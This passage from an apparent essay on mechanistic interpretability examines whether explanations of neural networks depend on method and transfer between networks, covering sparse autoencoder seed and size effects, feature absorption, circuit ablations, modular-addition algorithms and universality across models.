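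These two definitions can give different answers. The "John" neuron makes the same contribution for the password tool and for the Gospel, but different earlier neurons presumably activate it in the two cases. Neither answer is wrong, and a full account would include both what activates the neuron and what it contributes.

Both definitions also need thresholds, because no two activations have exactly the same causes and effects. Researchers have to choose how similar activations must be to count as having the same meaning, and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Facts about the network don't determine these choices, so two researchers who agree about everything its neurons do could report that 60 and 90 per cent of them, respectively, have one meaning.

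A person has to choose the threshold only once for each purpose, and a program can then apply it to every neuron in every network. To steer a model, it may be enough to know what each neuron mainly responds to. A researcher looking for rare and dangerous behaviour would have to set the threshold much lower to include weak activations and rare responses, and far fewer neurons would then appear to respond to only one kind of input.

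## One network studied with several methods

The sceptic's second premise is that substitute units, such as SAE entries, depend on the method that finds them. Researchers can test this by keeping the network fixed and changing one thing about the method at a time. Any change in the explanation must then come from the method.

Such a change doesn't always support the sceptic's view. The two methods may answer different questions, as a road map and a geological map of the same valley do. They may identify different parts but predict the same effects when someone intervenes on the network. Or they may give the same results for parts that are often active and differ only on those that are rarely active. Which of these explanations is possible depends on what the researchers changed.

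### What a researcher has to choose

As before, training an SAE means minimising the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The simplest form of the penalty S is the sum of the activations z. Researchers fix the length of each entry's direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. TopK, a popular alternative with no penalty, keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

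Before training, the researcher has to choose the number of entries, the value of λ or k, the layer, the text to run through the network, and the seed. Different layers hold different activations, so we should expect their entries to differ. The other choices are part of the method, and a researcher hoping to find the network's own features would want them to have little effect on the entries.

### Changing only the seed

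Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 entries, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting values.

The order of the entries is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to match them. Each entry has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired each entry in one SAE with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity of the paired directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if both its directions were matched to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

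By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their entries. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30 per cent. The researchers trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model, and about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's entries still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1). Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Shared entries had better descriptions on average, but a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss many interpretable entries that an SAE trained with another seed would contain.

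Larger dictionaries agreed less, as did SAEs that allowed more entries to be active at once. Longer training increased agreement, although *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. SAEs with the simple penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small simple-penalty SAEs on GPT-2 found that seeds shared more than 90 per cent of entries. The 30 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to all SAEs, but the trend with dictionary size is discouraging, because researchers use larger dictionaries on larger models.

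The two SAEs have the same objective and were trained on the same data from the same network, so a difference in task can't explain why they differ. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local minima, meaning that training can settle on different solutions from different starting points.

The reply about rare features is somewhat stronger, but rarity explains only part of the disagreement. The most frequently active entries appeared in all nine SAEs, and the least active appeared in only one. However, a significant number of unshared entries were active more often than entries that all nine SAEs shared.

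### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would yield the right set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken into smaller ones).

One study trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries each, and then inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

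Of the 1,536 entries in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" entry was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Larger SAEs also merge features that smaller ones keep apart, so researchers can't simply train the largest SAE possible. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

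To see why training produces the combinations, suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a blue square produces the activation vector h = blue + square. The smaller dictionary reconstructs h exactly with two entries, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The larger dictionary uses only one entry, of length 1 and pointing halfway between blue and square. Since h has length √2, this entry needs an activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

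The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though the network in this example represents colour and shape separately and the dictionary has no entry for "blue". We can't choose between SAEs by loss alone.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of its 49,152 entries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four to describe each original one. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

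The parts are therefore informative, but the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that its parts don't. The meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose size somebody chose, so there is no more reason to think its parts are atomic than to think the entries of any other SAE are. Its parts resembled the entries of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

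In this case, it is reasonable to say the methods answer different questions. A large dictionary describes a network in more detail than a small one, but someone who only wants to know whether a text is about mathematics doesn't need a separate entry for each branch of the subject. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

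A program can follow this advice by training SAEs of ten sizes and keeping the one that does best on a test. But someone has to supply the test, and an SAE that suits one task may work poorly for another.

### Feature absorption

A dictionary can mislead even when its size is right. In the earlier example, an entry for words that start with S stayed inactive on "short" because of feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case with an entry for words that start with L and one for "lion".

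Suppose the network represents "starts with L" as a direction a and "lion" as a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. The word "lion" then produces a + b, while "lemon", which has no direction of its own in this example, produces just a. Compare two dictionaries with two entries each:

| | Entries | Activations on "lemon" | Activations on "lion" | Penalty on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | a and b | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
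| Absorbing | a and (a + b)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the two words exactly, but the absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Its first entry is active on "lemon" and other words that start with L, so a person or program would describe it as "starts with L". But the entry is not active on "lion", an exception nobody would guess from the examples that activate it.

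The "blue square" dictionary needed nine entries instead of six, but absorption needs no extra entries. Every "lion" starts with L, so the SAE can safely build the general "starts with L" feature into the specific "lion" entry. Many features of interest are related in this way. For example, an entry that seems to detect insults may not activate on one very common insult that has its own entry.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this with first letters, where the right answer is known for every word. The study used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and trained simple classifiers to recognise a first letter from one entry, then from two, and so on. Adding the second entry made little difference for N but improved the classifier a lot for L, which showed that the SAE had split the L feature between at least two entries. The study then looked for words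 on which the main entries for a letter failed and a more specific entry took over. Absorption was more common in SAEs that were larger or sparser.

Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Sparser SAEs absorb more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they also agree more across seeds.

The reply about rare features doesn't help here either. Common words are likely to get their own entries, so the exceptions may be frequent. A causal test could detect the problem, since the activation for "lion" still contains the direction a. If a researcher removed that direction, the model should become worse at spelling "lion", even though the direction's entry was inactive. But the researcher would need to suspect that the feature was there.

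### Giving more weight to the busiest entries

The usual evaluations of SAEs average over all dictionary entries, so an entry active once in a million tokens counts as much as one active in every sentence. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead derive five requirements from what an explanation needs: each entry should stand for one concept, no two entries should stand for the same concept, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, every entry should be used, and only a few entries should be active on any input.

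They also measure an entry's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

dominance of entry i = |zᵢ| / (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

They sorted entries into four groups by average dominance and tested how well a description of each entry predicted its activity. A language model read the description and ranked three passages by how strongly it expected each to activate the entry. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

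Across more than 600 SAEs, the language model got the order right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, and it did not appear in two of the seven kinds of SAE. But it is inconvenient for researchers who use an SAE to explain an output, because they mostly look at dominant entries. The pattern also appeared in small artificial SAEs where Zhang and Wang knew the true concepts and didn't need a language model as judge.

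Dominant entries were also more likely to be near-duplicates. In a typical SAE, an entry in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many close matches among the decoder directions as the average active entry. Some of these pairs showed what Zhang and Wang call sharding, where two entries add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction but are active in different contexts. In one SAE, an entry for "the" and an entry for possessives such as "whose" had similar decoder directions but very different encoder directions. The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations had almost the same effect on the output.

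Sharding may affect the comparison of seeds. Paulo and Belrose required both directions of an entry to match. If one seed divided a concept by grammar and another by topic, the entries would fail this test even though they added the same thing to the reconstruction. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how SAEs divide a direction rather than which directions they find. Agreement under causal tests would then be more plausible, but testing this would require comparing the effects of the unmatched entries.

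Under this proposal, results still depend on the method. The five requirements don't include getting the same entries from another seed, so two quite different dictionaries might both satisfy them. The requirements also assume a suitable set of concepts at a suitable level of detail, and Leask and colleagues could not find such a set by changing the dictionary size.

### What a random network can show

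If an SAE finds thousands of interpretable entries in a language model, we need to know what the same procedure finds in an untrained model before we can tell whether those entries reflect anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) made this comparison and found that the metrics did not separate the two kinds of model.

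A transformer with random weights still receives a different vector for each token and carries it from layer to layer, so its activations contain a lot of information about the text. An SAE trained on these activations could have an entry that is active only on "lion", and the description "the word lion" would predict its activity perfectly. The score would be high because of structure in the text, even though the network does nothing useful with the word.

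The finding is mainly a criticism of the scores. A high score can't be the evidence that the entries found in a trained model are meaningful, though they may still be.

A proper control differs from the trained network only in its weights. The architecture, text, SAE settings and scoring method stay the same, and the trained network has to do clearly better. Randomising only some of the weights also helps. If the control keeps the trained embeddings, it has the same information about single words as the trained network, so any advantage the trained network has must come from its later layers.

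The control should also measure something that a random network can't have. A random network makes no useful predictions, so researchers can test whether an entry contributes to the trained model's correct ones. The reply about causal tests is strongest here, because a score for descriptions concerns only when an entry is active, not what it does. But causal tests also need controls, since the earlier results on causal abstraction showed that a sufficiently flexible map can pass a causal test on an untrained network.

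### Transcoder entries that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the entries that recur across different seeds in transcoders, which learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. They found that many of these entries are copies of single neurons.

For each transcoder entry, researchers looked for a neuron pole that responds to nearly the same direction in the input and adds nearly the same direction to the output. In most of the 13 public transcoders examined, the entries fell into two groups. One group closely matched a neuron in both respects, usually with a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, and the rest did not. In the later layers of many models, the matching entries accounted for about half of all activity despite being a small part of the dictionary. They were much less common in early layers.

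The researchers then trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in the seed, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with 20,480 neuron poles. Some of the results were:

| Entries in the transcoder | Recur with another seed | Match a neuron | Both | Share of activity from recurring entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
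| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

In the largest transcoder, about 91 per cent of the entries that matched a neuron recurred with another seed, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. Making the dictionary 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of recurring entries, bringing it close to the number of neuron poles in the layer.

The last column is a problem for the reply about rare features. Entries that don't recur are individually rare, but together they account for at least 70 per cent of the activity in these transcoders, so a researcher who ignored them would miss most of the explanation.

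These other entries also depended a lot on their random starting directions. They had a median similarity of 0.48 to those directions, while the entries that matched neurons had moved far from theirs. This helps explain why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, and it also means that a shared seed can create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so an earlier study that matched entries between neighbouring layers may have found more agreement than it would have with independently seeded SAEs.

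Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried initialising the transcoder's entries in the directions of neurons. The proportion of entries that ended up at least moderately similar to a neuron on the input side rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore reach the same training loss with very different entries. This is a practical example of what the proofs discussed earlier show, that several explanations of a network can pass the same test.

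Causal evidence suggests that the entries that match neurons matter more than the others. The researchers measured how small changes to the MLP layer's input change each of its outputs, and compared this with the transcoder. The agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was still about 0.3 when they used only the entries that matched neurons. With only the other entries, it was about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of transcoder entries that matched a small group of arithmetic neurons reduced its accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

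So the methods do agree under causal tests in this network, and the results favour the network's own units. This supports the previous section's case for neurons and weakens the second premise, because it suggests that researchers may need substitute units less often than they thought.

But some of the remaining entries are meaningful. The study also looked for entries that respond to common two-word phrases, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder entry contained the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with none for neurons. Results depended heavily on the training recipe, since the rates for two Qwen 3 4B transcoders were 2.6 and 21.7 per cent. In another example, three neurons with several meanings were active when Gemma had to translate the Russian word for "red", while transcoder entries that combined a few neurons represented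 "red" more cleanly.

The paper's appendix contains a more serious exception. With JumpReLU, another type of transcoder, about 67,000 entries recurred across seeds, and only about 13,000 of them matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the others are. Their general claim that the entries transcoders reliably find are mostly neurons therefore holds for the TopK transcoders but not for all transcoders. The large recurring group might reflect real structure that neurons don't show, or something about how JumpReLU transcoders learn. The causal comparison can't settle this, because it covered only small changes to the input and they didn't apply it separately to this group.

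### Circuits and the choice of ablation

Circuits also depend on method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders that the standard scores for circuits can be fragile. For example, a score can change depending on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove.

Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 5, of which 2 comes from a proposed circuit and 3 from a part outside it that contributes the same amount on every input. If researchers replace the outside part's output with its average output, the preference stays at 5 and the circuit seems to explain all of the preference. If they set that output to zero, the preference falls to 2 and the circuit seems to explain 40 per cent.

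Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Ablating with the average keeps whatever is the same for all inputs, so it tests whether the circuit explains the differences between inputs. Ablating with zero removes that constant part too, and so tests whether the circuit works without it. Comparing a circuit scored one way with a circuit scored the other would be a mistake. Once someone has chosen which of these to test, a program can use the same ablation for every circuit.

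### Circuits made of large or small parts

Li and Subramani studied how circuits change with the size of their parts, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions. In one version, the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, between 234 and 1,188 per model. In the other, they were individual MLP neurons, at least 229,000 per model.

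For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers selected the 10 per cent of the network's parts that seemed to matter most. The task's circuit was made up of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They then tested whether the circuit was consistent and specific, which the usual tests of a circuit leave out. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter from one example to the next, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

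They found the parts with two methods of estimating importance: EAP-IG, which averages over a series of steps, and RelP, the faster kind that Arora and colleagues used. The results were:

| | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Heads and layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
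| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and layers were consistent but not specific, while circuits of neurons were the reverse. They removed parts by setting them to zero, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with averages instead of zeros.

The two kinds of circuit are compatible. Suppose a model uses one set of neurons for 17 + 25 and a separate set in the same layer for 38 + 41. The circuits for the two sums then share that layer but none of its neurons. If science questions use other neurons in the layer, it appears in their circuit too. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

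So the reply that the methods answer different questions works well here, but neither answer is quite what people want from "the circuit for addition". The large parts are also used for many other tasks, and a list of neurons covers little of what happens in a given sum. Using SAE entries instead of neurons didn't help much. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE entries were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

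Consistency may also be low because the model itself uses different neurons for different sums. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain nearly all of how Llama chose between verb forms. But that task involves the same choice between singular and plural in every sentence, while science questions have much less in common with each other.

### Two methods that should agree

The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is harder to dismiss, because both estimate the importance of the same parts on the same examples. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 for heads and layers, and 0.16 for neurons. Circuits of heads and layers that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.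 Knowing which method produced a circuit of heads and layers would therefore help a researcher predict its contents more than knowing which task it was for.

For most tasks, removing a circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts. Passing this causal test shows that a circuit contains some important parts, but not that it contains all of them or that another method would find the same ones. If a task depends on many parts, two methods can find different ones, and removing either set will do damage.

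Both methods approximate a more direct causal test, in which researchers run the model on a slightly altered input, copy one part's activation into the original run, and measure how much the answer changes. Each model has at most 1,188 heads and layers, so a program could run this test on all of them for a sample of examples and show which method comes closer. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons this way would take far more computation. The test also changes only one part at a time, so it could miss parts that matter only in combination, as in the logic-gate example.

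## The same findings looked for in several networks

The sceptic's third premise is that a finding in one network gives no reason to expect the same finding in another. Researchers test this by studying the same question in several networks, which may differ only in their random seed or also in size, design or training data. They also have to decide what counts as the same finding, which is difficult even for networks trained only to add two numbers.

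### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, much as a 12-hour clock does, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained the main model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add the rest. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

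The trained model places each number a on several circles, at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and it determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention and MLP layers then find the angle of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

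Finally, the model gives each candidate answer c a score based on cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The main model used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it gave them equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

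Removing these five frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The cosine formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the model's output scores. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in models with different depths, amounts of training data and primes in place of 113.

### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small design change seemed to produce a different algorithm. They trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, and fixed the attention weights in some of them so that every position received equal attention. The trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock, has to multiply numbers derived from a and b. A transformer can use adjustable attention for this, but fixed attention only adds its inputs.

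The models with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which is based on the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 each add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, which meets the edge halfway between 12 and 1 and halfway between 6 and 7. Each sum has its own line, so the model can identify the sum from the line closest to the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

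The two algorithms give a candidate c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles with different frequencies makes up for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza model, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in a single circle's scores, and the Clock formula for 75 per cent.

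"The Clock and the Pizza" also introduces two measurements that tell the algorithms apart automatically, and applies them to many networks that differ in small steps in how freely attention can vary. Across these steps, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on their width.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that learned the task, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers had embeddings that formed clean circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

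### A shared geometry

If networks trained on the same sums learn unrelated algorithms, there seems little hope of finding common circuits in language models. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two algorithms are not unrelated. Instead of interpreting neurons one by one, they grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and studied each group as a whole. The input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately

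N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of a and b activate the neuron most. Suppose the two phases are equal in every neuron of a group. The whole group then depends on just two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the midpoint, multiplied by two, so the group contains exactly what the Pizza algorithm needs. If the phases are unrelated, the group depends on four quantities and its activity traces out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The flat disc of midpoints is a projection of this torus.

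A neuron with equal phases is most active when a and b are equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The pairs clustered around a = b with both fixed and adjustable attention, and the two distributions were almost the same. The researchers also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the frequency group they examined, as in a Pizza network. The researchers conclude that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur naturally. Only a design that kept the two inputs separate on their way into the MLP learned the torus.

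This removes what looked like a clear counterexample to universality, but the networks still aren't identical. In one measurement, Zhong and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none). The value was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock. A shared geometry in the first layer doesn't remove this difference. The mathematical argument also assumes neurons of the form above, and it isn't clear how well this describes the many networks without circular embeddings.

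### What counts as the same algorithm

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked the same question about a larger family of tasks. Mathematicians call a set of operations a group if any two can be combined into a third and each can be undone. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards form a group, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a third. The networks were given two operations from a group and had to name the one they combine into.

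Chughtai and colleagues found that a network represents each operation a as a matrix ρ(a). It multiplies two matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), then gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Most groups have several basic sets of matrices that would work. The main five-card network used two of them, one of which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Networks with different designs consistently used the same general algorithm, but the number of sets, the choice of sets and the order in which networks learned them varied with the random seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues considered this compelling evidence that networks share underlying principles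 (weak universality) but not particular features and circuits (strong universality).

Whether two networks do the same thing depends on how much detail the description includes. Two networks may both add by combining angles, but only one of them may use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. Similarly, if a whole number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

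A description that fits several networks can also be hard to find. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by these exponents leaves only a few frequencies. The networks used a familiar method, but a program that searched for frequencies in the ordinary order would have missed it.

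The general idea also holds in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on pictures that represented numbers and found that it, too, adds them using periodic features and trigonometric identities.

For these tasks, the sceptic's third premise is right about the details but not about general principles. The details matter less than they might seem to, because a program can now find any new network's frequencies in moments. But people first had to discover that frequencies were what to look for, and a program will keep using a misleading category unless someone notices the problem. For example, Zhong and colleagues' automatic measurements consistently sorted networks into Clocks and Pizzas, but researchers still disagree about whether these are two algorithms.

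### Heads that attend to the previous token

No one has explained a language model as completely as these small networks, so researchers compare parts of language models instead. Trott lists five axes of correspondence between circuits: function, position, timing in training, relations to other parts, and region of weight space. He considers only function strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. Researchers can use the other axes to decide where and when to look, and agreement on several axes makes it more likely that two circuits match.

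His own experiment concerned heads that attend to the preceding token. Let A(i, j) be the share of attention that a head gives to token j when it is processing token i. For a sentence of n tokens, the head's score is

[A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Trott scored each attention head on a sentence by the average share of its attention that it gives to the preceding token. He then averaged these scores over the sentences of ten English stories. He did this for every head in nine seeds of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training.

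The highest score in each model rose at nearly the same point in training, after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher score. The correlation between the curves of two models averaged 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes.

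The position of the heads was much less regular. In the smallest models, the strongest heads tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, scores tended only weakly to peak in the middle layers. Knowing where the head is in one model would therefore do little to help a researcher find it in the next, although a program can compute the score for every head very quickly.

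Trott acknowledges that the experiment tested the easiest case. The heads are simple, the models share their training data, and he measured where the heads attend but not what their output does. Two heads with the same score could pass on different information about the preceding token. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the heads correspond functionally, the one axis he considers essential.

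Trott also considers the objection that transfer between networks won't matter once software can analyse each new network from scratch. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the results from so many networks. That seems right, but he is conceding that a method can transfer when its findings do not. Chughtai and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that if universality is false, researchers should put more effort into automated techniques that they can apply directly to the models of interest.

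### Induction heads and universal neurons

Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, are the strongest case for universality in language models. Trott reports that earlier studies found matches across models on four of his five axes. Heads that meet the functional definition appear in models of various sizes, develop at similar points in training, and tend to be at similar relative depths. By definition, they also work with a head that attends to the previous token.

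A plausible reason is that text often repeats itself, so a model can improve its predictions by copying what followed the same token earlier. This takes only two attention heads working together. Trott suggests looking for other mechanisms that are as closely tied to tokens and to the training objective. Mechanisms that researchers define through abstract human concepts may be less likely to recur.

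But induction, the behavior that recurs across networks, may be only part of what an induction head does. In their debate with Nanda, Shlegeris and Greenblatt estimated that induction explains a small share of these heads' contribution to the model. Two heads could therefore both pass the test for induction but differ in most of their other effects. Researchers also disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

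Individual neurons recur less often. In 2024 Gurnee and co-workers compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only a small share of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that was active on the same text. This one-to-one comparison is strict. One network might have a neuron for cars while another has separate neurons for car doors and car wheels, and neither of those would closely match the car neuron, even though both networks detect cars.

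Gurnee's result is compatible with the neuron audits described earlier, since a neuron can be interpretable without recurring in other networks. But if neurons don't recur, an automated method would have to describe each new model's neurons from scratch.

### Rotating one network onto another

Networks may also share features but store them in different directions. The symmetry of the residual stream allows this, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, claims that this is what happens.

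McCann took an SAE trained on one network and used it to reconstruct the activations of another that differed only in its random seed. He measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, the score was negative in most layers.

He then ran the same text through both networks and found the rotation R that brought their activations closest together:

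minimise ‖A₂R − A₁‖

Corresponding rows of A₁ and A₂ contain the two networks' activations at the same point in the text. After this correction, the old SAE reconstructed the new network's activations with a score of 0.85 to 0.99. The rotations were large and statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann obtained similar results with tiny two-layer transformers that he trained to check whether brackets match.

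If this holds generally, a researcher could transfer a dictionary of features from one network to another with a single matrix multiplication. However, reconstruction is a weak test of whether the features are the same, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without its entries representing the right things. In the bracket networks, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations, and it scored 0.94 to 0.98.

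A better test is whether an entry is active on the same text in both networks. In the Pythia models, the correlation between an entry's activity in the two networks was close to zero before the rotation and averaged 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Only 15 to 51 per cent of entries had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers a good deal of shared structure, but many of the old descriptions would be unreliable in the new network.

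Another result in the preprint is hard to reconcile with the main claim. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, and the features' decoder directions matched across models without any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. If the models' activations differ by a random rotation, these directions should too. In 512 dimensions, even the best match among several thousand random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and kept some of them, which is known to create false agreement.

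McCann considers the main gap to be the lack of a test on models with more than 10 billion parameters. The test would take little compute for any two models with public weights and residual streams of the same width, since it needs only one batch of text.

### Matching SAE entries between models

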